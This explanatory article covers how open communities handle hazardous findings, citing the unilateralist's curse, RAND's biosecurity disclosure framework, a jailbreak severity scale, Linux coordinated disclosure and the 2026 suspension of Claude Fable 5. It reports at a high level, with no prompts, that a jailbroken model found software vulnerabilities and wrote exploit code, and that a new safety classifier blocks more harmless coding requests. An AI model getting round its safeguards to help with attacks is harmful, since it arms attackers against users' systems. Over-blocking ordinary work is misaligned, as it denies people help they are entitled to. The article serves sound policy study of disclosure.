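# How open research communities handle hazardous findings

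## Open communities and the hazardous findings they produce

An open-participation community is a research community that anyone may join and contribute to without a check of identity or background. These communities produce much of the world's software and some of its research in biology and machine learning. Members usually publish what they find. Occasionally a member finds something that strangers could use to do serious harm, such as a flaw in an operating system or a prompt that bypasses an AI model's safeguards. The community then has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to publish. It has few of the powers that a weapons laboratory or a drug company would use in the same position. It cannot classify a document, and it often does not know who its members are.

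### Who takes part

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. The people who look after a project, its maintainers, are often volunteers. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* takes its figure from a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. Anyone can find a security flaw, and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts reports by email from anybody with a working address. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the security team keeps a reporter's identity private unless the reporter agrees otherwise, and it cannot sign non-disclosure agreements because it is not a formal body. For people who contribute code, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, changed the kernel's rule from "your real name" to "a known identity", which allows pseudonyms but not anonymous contributions.

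DIY (do-it-yourself) biologists run experiments in garages, kitchens and shared community laboratories. The movement's own history, *About DIYbio.org*, begins in May 2008, when about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to ask whether molecular biology could be a hobby. A dozen were graduate students, and one was a teenager who had come with his father. *DIY Biology* (Eireiner, 2025), a survey with 154 respondents, estimates that the movement now has perhaps a few thousand members worldwide. "Hobbyist" is a slightly misleading word for them, because 76% of the survey's respondents held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences, according to *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025), which rests mainly on interviews with 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany.

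Researchers in open machine learning post their code with their papers, and some developers release open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Outsiders can also rebuild what a company holds back. In 2019, while OpenAI was delaying the release of its larger GPT-2 language models, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the students' aim as showing that partial publication was futile.

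Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of it happens inside AI companies, but some is done openly by independent researchers, at weekend hackathons, in fellowships such as MATS, and on public forums such as LessWrong, where people can post under pseudonyms. Fellowships choose whom to admit, but nobody needs one to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many people who find ways around AI safeguards just post them on X.

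### Why they do not vet members

DIY biology communities avoid background checks partly on principle, because the checks would contradict their aim of opening science to people whom institutions leave out. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* finds that their codes treat open access to biotechnology as a duty.

The practical reasons against vetting seem at least as strong. Vetting takes staff, and these communities have hardly any. The British organisers whom Eireiner interviewed run their laboratories around day jobs and cannot find enough qualified volunteers to train newcomers, let alone investigate them. Some groups fail to answer their messages. One organiser already worried that membership fees exclude people, and making members pay for vetting would exclude more.

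Software projects also cannot verify what contributors tell them. When QEMU, an open-source project, dropped its real-name rule, the developer who wrote the change reasoned that some contributors were almost certainly using pseudonyms already. The rule caught no one and put off honest people. *SubmittingPatches*, a similar proposal for the version-control program Git, would accept any name and email address that are distinctive and not misleading, because the project mainly wants to be able to reach contributors with questions. However, a participant on the Git mailing list pointed out that an anonymous contributor might work for an organisation under United States sanctions. This concern is about legal exposure, and a project could address it without learning whether a contributor is dangerous.

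A community that vetted its participants would mostly lose people to check its work. According to the Linux kernel documentation, kernel developers want most bugs handled in public because a small closed group is more likely to overlook a valid use of the code and has less capacity to test a fix. People who are excluded also tend to go elsewhere. In April 2009 iGEM, a competition in biological engineering, barred amateur teams over safety liability, and the amateurs carried on without it and organised their own safety working group.

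DIY biologists also say that their field screens people informally. One Canadian told Eireiner that nobody succeeds in DIY biology without working alongside others who know them. This is plausible for a shared laboratory but much less so for a garage. Eireiner's sample probably under-represents people who work alone. A few of her interviewees worried about visitors who know little about biosafety, but even they did not want regulators to intervene. Some laboratories check people's conduct even though they do not check their backgrounds. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, requires everyone who works at the bench to complete a safety orientation, whatever their education, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*.

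The deeper problem with vetting is that it screens a community's members, when the person who misuses a finding may be a reader of its public forum who never applied to join. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) observes that someone who produces dangerous information may have neither the wish nor the ability to misuse it. As long as a community publishes openly, its main safeguard has to be how it handles the finding.

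### Hazardous findings and information hazards

A hazardous finding is a research result, method, tool or dataset that others could use to cause serious harm. In the mousepox experiment of 2001, a standard example, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations gave the mousepox virus a gene that affects the immune system, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people feared that a similar change might let smallpox escape its vaccine too.

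The finding was also dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Some experts thought the paper helped security, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and so prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can clearly separate the dangerous part of biology from the rest, because so much of biology is dual-use to some degree. They look instead at uplift, the usual word for how much capacity for harm a piece of information adds to what is already widely available.

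The risk itself has a name from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or the possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term thus refers to the risk, where "hazardous finding" refers to the thing found. Bostrom's catalogue is far wider than security and takes in blackmail and spoiled film endings. For research communities the useful part is his account of how dangerous information travels:

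- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in a general notion that a capable person can work out alone. The thought of building a bomb from nuclear fission is Bostrom's example, and the mere demonstration that such a bomb works would also help an imitator.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. An attacker faces a huge search among possible methods, and a warning shortens it.

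As an example of an attention hazard, Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Open communities usually compromise by publishing a result and withholding the details, which addresses data hazards but does almost nothing about idea hazards. If a community then argues in public about what it withheld, it also creates an attention hazard. Bostrom deliberately does not weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness, so researchers can use his typology to identify the kind of hazard a finding poses, but not to decide whether to publish it.

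In computing, an exploit is working code or instructions that turn a flaw into an attack. The security company Theori (2026) took full control of a machine with an exploit of only 732 bytes for Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that became public in April 2026. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get around its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

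A capability insight is an idea or result that helps people build more powerful AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to convey human wishes to machines, and companies later used it to turn raw language models into commercial chatbots. Capability insights are the hardest of these findings to reason about because they may have no identifiable attacker or victim.

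### Four questions that limit the choices

Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote it partly because AI researchers on both sides of the argument over releasing GPT-2 were borrowing reasoning from computer security, where disclosure often helps defenders more. Much of the framework depends on three questions: whether someone can fix the problem, how soon others will find it, and what else an attacker needs. Open weights require a fourth question, which is whether anyone can recall them after release.

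Software flaws can usually be fixed. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. But a patch doesn't help users until it reaches them. The patch for Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, entered the kernel's code on 1 April 2026, four weeks before the public announcement, yet UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* warned at disclosure that most Linux distributions released since 2017 were affected. Attackers were soon using the flaw, according to CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*.

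Vulnerabilities outside software are harder to fix. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example, and *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns against following the hackers' custom of announcing vulnerabilities publicly in biosecurity, where a patch may be impossible. Some misuse of AI can't be patched either. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a weakness that no software update can remove.

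A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter it or shut it off. Access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, stopped within days of launch after the US government intervened over an alleged jailbreak. A developer cannot alter or shut off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Published papers and exploits cannot be recalled either, though a good patch can make an exploit useless.

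If others will discover the same hazard within a week, keeping it secret achieves little and delays the defence. Linux maintainers face an extreme case of this. The Linux kernel documentation tells anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report such bugs at once, often on the same day. Such rapid rediscovery weakens the case for an embargo, the agreed period in which a reported flaw stays private.

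However, the argument from rediscovery is easy to abuse. Every researcher in a field can say that someone else will publish a finding anyway, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that each ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Lewis and colleagues note that publishing even an easily rediscovered fact can be dangerous when potential attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it alone.

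The last question is whether misuse needs materials that a supplier controls. Someone who has read how to alter a virus may still have to order DNA. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) describes screening those orders as a concrete starting point for defence because it sits near a physical bottleneck. Supplier controls have gaps, however, and experimenters quoted in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* report that suppliers who ship only to business addresses do not check that the business exists. Software attacks rarely have a comparable point of control.

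| Finding | Can someone fix it? | Can anyone recall it? | How soon will others find it? | Does misuse need controlled materials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel flaw | Yes, often within weeks, but users must update | No, once an exploit is public | Often soon; sometimes the same day when AI tools find it | No |
| Pathogen method | Slowly, if at all | No | Varies widely | Often: synthetic DNA, samples, equipment |
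| Open weights | Not in copies that others hold | No | Depends on the cost of training a similar model | Only computing hardware |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Usually, once the developer knows | Not the prompt, but the developer can change or withdraw the model | Probably soon, if it combines public techniques | An account with the developer; perhaps physical materials for the harm itself |
| Capability insight | No; there is no defect to repair | No | Uncertain; sooner if several groups are close | Large amounts of computing power, in some cases |

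The jailbreak row looks most like the kernel row, which gives some hope that the methods of open-source security can be reused for jailbreaks. The resemblance is disputed. Google has held that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, so fixing one jailbreak promptly may still leave many others working. A jailbreak that also works on a model with open weights belongs partly in the open-weights row, because the developer cannot update copies that others have downloaded.

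Capability insights fit the security model least well. Shevlane and Dafoe limited their analysis to deliberate misuse, and a general advance in AI fits that analysis only loosely. There is no one to report the insight to privately and nothing to patch, so a deadline would serve no purpose, and researchers have nearly all their control before publication.

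## Judging how dangerous a finding is, and who decides

Several people often know of the same hazardous finding, because they discovered it independently or because the finder told colleagues, and any of them can publish it without asking the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too much publication even when everyone means well. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

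### The unilateralist's curse

In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but the most optimistic member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details soon become widely known, so that one scientist has in effect decided for the whole group.

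Suppose that publishing some finding would do more harm than good, and that 20 people hold it. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 36%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

With 100 holders, the risk is over 99%. To bring the risk for a group of 20 back down to 5%, each member would need an error rate of about one in 390, which is a lot to expect of anyone judging a new kind of danger.

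Bostrom and colleagues derive the individual error rate from a simple model. Publication has a true value V*, which is negative if publishing would do net harm. Each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is smaller than x. A person mistakes a harmful publication for a beneficial one when their error exceeds −V*, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). Among N people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

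If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an individual error rate of 5% corresponds to a V* of about −1.6, which is a fairly clear case. In closer cases, the chance of wrongly publishing rises much faster as the group grows. At a V* of −1, each person errs about 16% of the time, and a group of four already has about a 50% chance of publishing.

In this model, the highest estimate decides the matter, and it gets more extreme as the group grows. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased and the average of the group's estimates would be roughly right. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and overpays.

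Real communities differ from the model in two ways. People who read the same forum tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the risk that a lone optimist will publish. If all 20 holders always erred together, the risk would be 5% again. Finders also want credit, money or attention, which pushes each of them towards publishing. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 64% is best read as an illustration.

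There are also real cases, though they are difficult to judge. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether this was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a mistake in 1859 when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, which many other people could have done but had not.

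### Remedies and objections

They propose a "principle of conformity" as a general remedy and describe three ways to apply it. Under this principle, people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action.

The most obvious approach is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails for hazardous findings, because the people who hold them may not know of one another and sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute. A researcher can't ask a public forum whether to reveal a jailbreak without revealing a good part of it.

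Holders can also correct their own judgement without talking to anyone. A holder's decision to publish only makes a difference if everyone else has decided against it. So each should estimate the value of publishing as if all the others had examined the same finding and judged publication harmful. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which both the true values and the errors follow standard bell curves. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. They doubt that many people could do this calculation. But holders can easily follow the direction of the correction by requiring stronger reasons to publish when more people probably hold the finding and have kept quiet about it.

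The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the bias. It is more sensible to follow existing institutions or hold a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines. Where no vote is possible, someone with a hazardous finding can imagine one and publish only if a majority would probably approve. An imagined vote suits open communities best because it works even if the members have never met.

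The main reply to all this is that the curse also works against openness, as Bostrom and colleagues accept. When an action needs everybody's consent, any one person can block it, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. The same mathematics then applies in reverse, and the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. Assume again that errors are independent, and that each of a forum's five reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless post. If any one reviewer can block a post, the forum will block about 23% of harmless posts. If it takes three, the figure falls to about 0.1%.

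A single person can also undo secrecy, because withholding a finding requires everyone in the group to stay quiet indefinitely. But wrongly publishing a finding is harder to reverse than wrongly suppressing it, since nobody can withdraw a published finding, while a suppressed one can still come out later, often because someone else rediscovers it. This seems a good reason to lean towards caution when the possible harm is severe, as long as the delay doesn't leave users exposed to a flaw that someone could be fixing.

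*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, objects more broadly. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that humans already face heavy pressure to conform, so a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If the officials with access to the papers had voted, they would presumably have told him to keep silent. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the imagined electorate could include outsiders, many of whom would have backed Ellsberg.

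The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, which it accepts need particular caution. Exploit code and pathogen methods fall in or near that exception, so we can learn little about them from the list of heroes. The objection is stronger when a finding embarrasses an institution, for instance by showing that a company's safeguards don't work. The people who would vote against publication may then be protecting themselves.

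### Scoring a jailbreak

A shared scale might improve people's judgements, while voting only combines them. If the scale cut each person's error rate from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 holders would wrongly publish would fall from 64% to 18%. However, people who rely on the scale will all make whatever mistakes are built into it.

Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for about two decades, but a scoring failure still occurred in the Copy Fail case. AI companies had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with partner companies. The scale covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, and scorers rate each one on four axes.

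| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No gain over existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
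| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

The scorer starts with capability gain, the scale's name for uplift. The scorer measures this against what attackers can already get, including vulnerability scanners, public attack tools and other companies' models. The score goes down if a jailbroken model mixes good and useless answers that only an expert could tell apart. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, or "informational".

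Otherwise the scorer rates the other axes. Capability gain and ease of weaponization look similar, but capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could help experts a great deal and still require a specialist in prompting to reproduce it.

The four scores add up to an initial level from 0 to 4, where 1 is low, 2 medium, 3 high and 4 critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The scorer may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it are that the developer has no quick fix, that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another, or that a single output is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

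Under this rule, a company can't calculate an awkward score and then argue for a lower one, but it can still give low scores on the individual axes. A company that rates the capability gain at zero never reaches the rest of the scale, so a great deal depends on that one judgement.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging component that a great many programs use. Suppose that someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell, at a time when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been substantial. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the gain is zero and so is the CJS level, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases. (The ban on lowering a level doesn't prevent this drop. It applies within one assessment, and a later assessment starts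 afresh.)

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against what already exists makes sense for deciding which reports to handle first. The baseline includes other companies' models, though, so a jailbreak of one model is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is correct for each company individually, since attackers would gain little from that jailbreak. But if every company reasons this way, the total help available to attackers can keep rising without any single jailbreak getting a high score.

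The discoverability axis gives a jailbreak a score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, and the maximum score if the reporter posts it online. This reflects the danger fairly, but it also means that careful reporters may see their findings ranked as less urgent than those of people who post first.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

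### Scoring a biosecurity finding

The CJS scale indicates how fast a developer should respond, but it does not cover whether a researcher should publish. Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues (2025) address that question in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation that needed rules for its own biosecurity work. Their procedure starts before researchers have a finding to score.

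The lead researcher fills in a short form, usually in under half an hour, and submits it with the project proposal. It covers what dangerous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how severe the harm might be, and what benefits would be lost if RAND dropped the project or restricted its results. The opening question is whether the project is likely to generate an information hazard, and a researcher who answers "no" can skip the rest of that section. The team completes a longer form, which takes about an hour, within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication, to catch hazards that nobody expected.

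On the longer form, the researchers score four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), using probability ranges adapted from a standard for American intelligence analysts. They score another four about consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They average each set, adjust the averages and look up the result on a five-by-five grid, which gives one of four answers:

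- Low risk: carry on without restrictions.
- Intermediate risk: do the research, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets.
- High risk: do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
- Critical risk: do not do the research.

A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence score of 2, for example, comes out as intermediate.

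Atanda and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the grid, which puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band, although one is a hundred times the other. For a harm on the scale of a pandemic, that difference could matter more than everything else on the form. They advise researchers to judge unlikely but grave events especially carefully, and perhaps to calculate expected harm directly. The advice is sensible, but the scoring is still least reliable for the findings that people worry about most. Atanda and colleagues tried their questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but they do not report whether different reviewers arrived at the same scores.

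RAND's framework is the better of the two for deciding about publication, because it counts benefits and ties each score to an action. It is also much harder for an open community to adopt. It requires a proposal stage and managers who can stop a project, and someone working outside an institution has neither. Anyone with a finding and a copy of the criteria can use the CJS scale. An open community could still borrow RAND's questions, perhaps as a short checklist that authors complete before posting.

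### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the American government had about a day to judge how dangerous a jailbreak was, and they had no shared scale for it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

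*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Early that evening, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

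Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, describes a small number of simple, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned in it that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. The company's 30 June account gives more evidence and mentions the exploit code, which the original statement left out. By then, Anthropic had tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

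Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders largely agreed with its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

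The government gave more than one reason for its decision:

- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.
- An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and because Anthropic would not pause the release.
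- Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.
- Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

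These reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more if a hostile intelligence service is likely to use it. But each would need different evidence, and the government has published very little. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with government specialists on a fix. An official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found the company's early changes inadequate and prompted further changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.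 Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but weak against this one technique.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's announcement referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That wording leaves open whether the original alarm was justified.

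On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero or close to it for capability gain, which would put it at or near the bottom of the CJS scale. This is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic published the scale after the dispute and its leading criterion favours Anthropic's side. The danger depends mainly on whether the technique could produce more than the outputs in Amazon's report. If it could not, the suspension took a useful model away from defenders and denied attackers almost nothing. If a more persistent user could have drawn out abilities that only Mythos-class models have, the fact that weaker models can match a handful of examples proves little. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. The government ran its own tests but has not released them.

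The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. There is much less public evidence on whether foreign intelligence services were likely to get hold of the models. A jailbreak scale shouldn't cover that second question, because it concerns the models and their users. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have found out on the first day which of the two questions they disagreed about.

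### Who should score

The finder knows the technique best but often knows little about the harm. Atanda and colleagues expect that researchers will be unable to answer some of their questions about consequences, and they accept "I don't know" as a reply. Finders also have a stake in the score. A biologist who wants to publish would prefer a low one, while a jailbreaker hoping for a reward would prefer a high one. A finder's score is useful as a first report, but if it is also the final decision, the community again faces the unilateralist's curse.

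A model's developer can test a jailbreak thoroughly and compare it with what other models do, as Anthropic did within weeks. But developers who grade jailbreak reports have a reason to understate their own failures. Publishing the criteria helps because it lets outsiders recalculate the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the CJS scale, also want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics.

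In theory, a community panel is the best answer to the unilateralist's curse. If five people each err 5% of the time, independently, a majority vote among them goes wrong about once in 900 cases, whether the error is to publish or to suppress. In practice the five will share some blind spots, and each is one more person who could leak the finding. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to carry out an action may lean towards enthusiasts, since people who thought it unwise never acquired the ability. A panel on jailbreaks should therefore include some people who do not make them. The community should also appoint the panel before a finding turns up, so that finders cannot pick sympathetic reviewers. Even then, an open community can't force anyone to consult the panel or obey it.

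An outside body avoids some of these conflicts of interest if it is really independent. At RAND, managers can call in an independent review group for difficult cases, but they decide when to convene it and can ignore its advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and have a third-party organisation grade jailbreaks for all developers against one standard.

Governments have intelligence about attackers that nobody else has, and they can enforce a decision. The Fable 5 case shows the drawbacks of letting them decide. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's letter did not go through an interagency review and did not need one. A single department could therefore halt a release, which is the same problem as in the Security Council. The criteria are also secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House said in August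 that it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but would not disclose the contents. Independent researchers who find a jailbreak therefore can't use the framework to judge how dangerous their finding is.

The most practical way to judge jailbreaks of hosted models is probably for the developer to score them on a public scale and for an outside body to hear appeals. A new pathogen method or capability insight has no developer to score it, so a small panel that decides by majority vote may be the best an open community can manage.

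## Private reporting with a deadline in open-source security

Open-source projects mostly use coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a dangerous flaw first tells the people who can fix it, then tells the public once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The Linux kernel's version is one of the best documented. Its developers accept reports from strangers, but they and the companies that distribute Linux routinely keep flaws private for days or weeks.

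### One flaw from report to publication

On 19 June 2026 someone using the name manizada emailed the Linux kernel's security team about a flaw in Open vSwitch, kernel code that passes network traffic between virtual machines. An ordinary user could exploit the flaw to take complete control of an affected computer. The team did not need to know who manizada was, because a stranger can meet its reporting requirements as well as anyone. According to the Linux kernel documentation, every reporter should provide the affected versions, a description of the problem, the conditions that trigger it and a reproducer, which is a way to make the bug happen so that developers can test a fix. The team may abandon a report if its sender stops answering questions.

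Reporters write directly to the maintainers of the affected code and usually copy the security team. According to the documentation, all official maintainers are trusted, so sending a report to the wrong one creates only a little extra email. Most of the issues reported to the security team turn out to be ordinary bugs.

The Linux kernel flaw CVE-2026-64531 took about five weeks to fix. On 23 July, a notice about it went to linux-distros, a private mailing list for the people who handle security at Linux distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Debian or Ubuntu). The fix shipped the next day in the stable kernels, which distributions build on (The Hacker News, 2026). Openwall, the security project that hosts linux-distros, requires anyone who writes to the list to propose a publication date (*Operating system distribution security contact lists*). The date for this flaw was at first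 Monday 27 July, then slipped by a day. On the morning of 28 July, manizada announced the flaw on oss-security, a public mailing list (*OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)*, 2026).

Openwall records this as a five-day embargo because it counts from the message to linux-distros. The flaw stayed private for 39 days after the first email to the kernel team.

The patch was public for the last four of those days. Openwall normally considers a flaw public as soon as its fix is, but it has made an exception for kernel flaws that the security team has just handled, because a patch often doesn't look like a security fix. Only the patch's importance was still secret, and an attacker who reads patches closely can work out that kind of secret without a leak.

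Publication didn't protect everyone either, because several kernel series were no longer supported and would never get the fix. The Hacker News advised people without a patched kernel to block the Open vSwitch module if they didn't need it.

### Who is trusted with the secret

The people who find flaws are not vetted, but the people who receive the reports are. Anyone with an email address can write to linux-distros. The only test is that the subject line must contain the four characters "[vs]", which filters out spam and shows that the sender has read the rules. Joining the list is much harder. Openwall's main conditions for a distribution are these:

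- It must be actively maintained and have users outside its own organisation.
- It must have a public record, going back at least a year, of fixing security flaws and releasing the fixes within 10 days of publication.
- It should not simply rebuild another distribution's software, unless it can show that early notice would speed up its own fixes.
- Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person who has been active on oss-security for years, must vouch for at least one of the people applying.
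- It must take part in public security discussions and be willing to do some of the list's work.

Applications are discussed on oss-security, where anyone can object. The track record is partly a test of need, since a distribution that takes months to fix a flaw gains little from a week's warning. Openwall subscribes named individuals, each with an encryption key, and does not accept addresses that forward mail to a group.

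Vetting only the recipients makes sense because finders already know the flaw. Turning them away would protect nobody and might encourage them to post or sell it. Distributions learn of the flaw only through the list, so vetting them can limit who finds out. They are also easier to judge because they work in public for years, while a finder may appear only once.

Under a need-to-know rule, members may tell a colleague about a flaw only if that person has to work on the fix or, in rare extreme cases, has to protect the systems that the distribution's users depend on most. The colleague must accept the same terms. Members may not hint at the flaw in public or give customers the fix early, even without saying what it is for. A member who leaks must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate how far the information spread, and explain what will prevent another leak.

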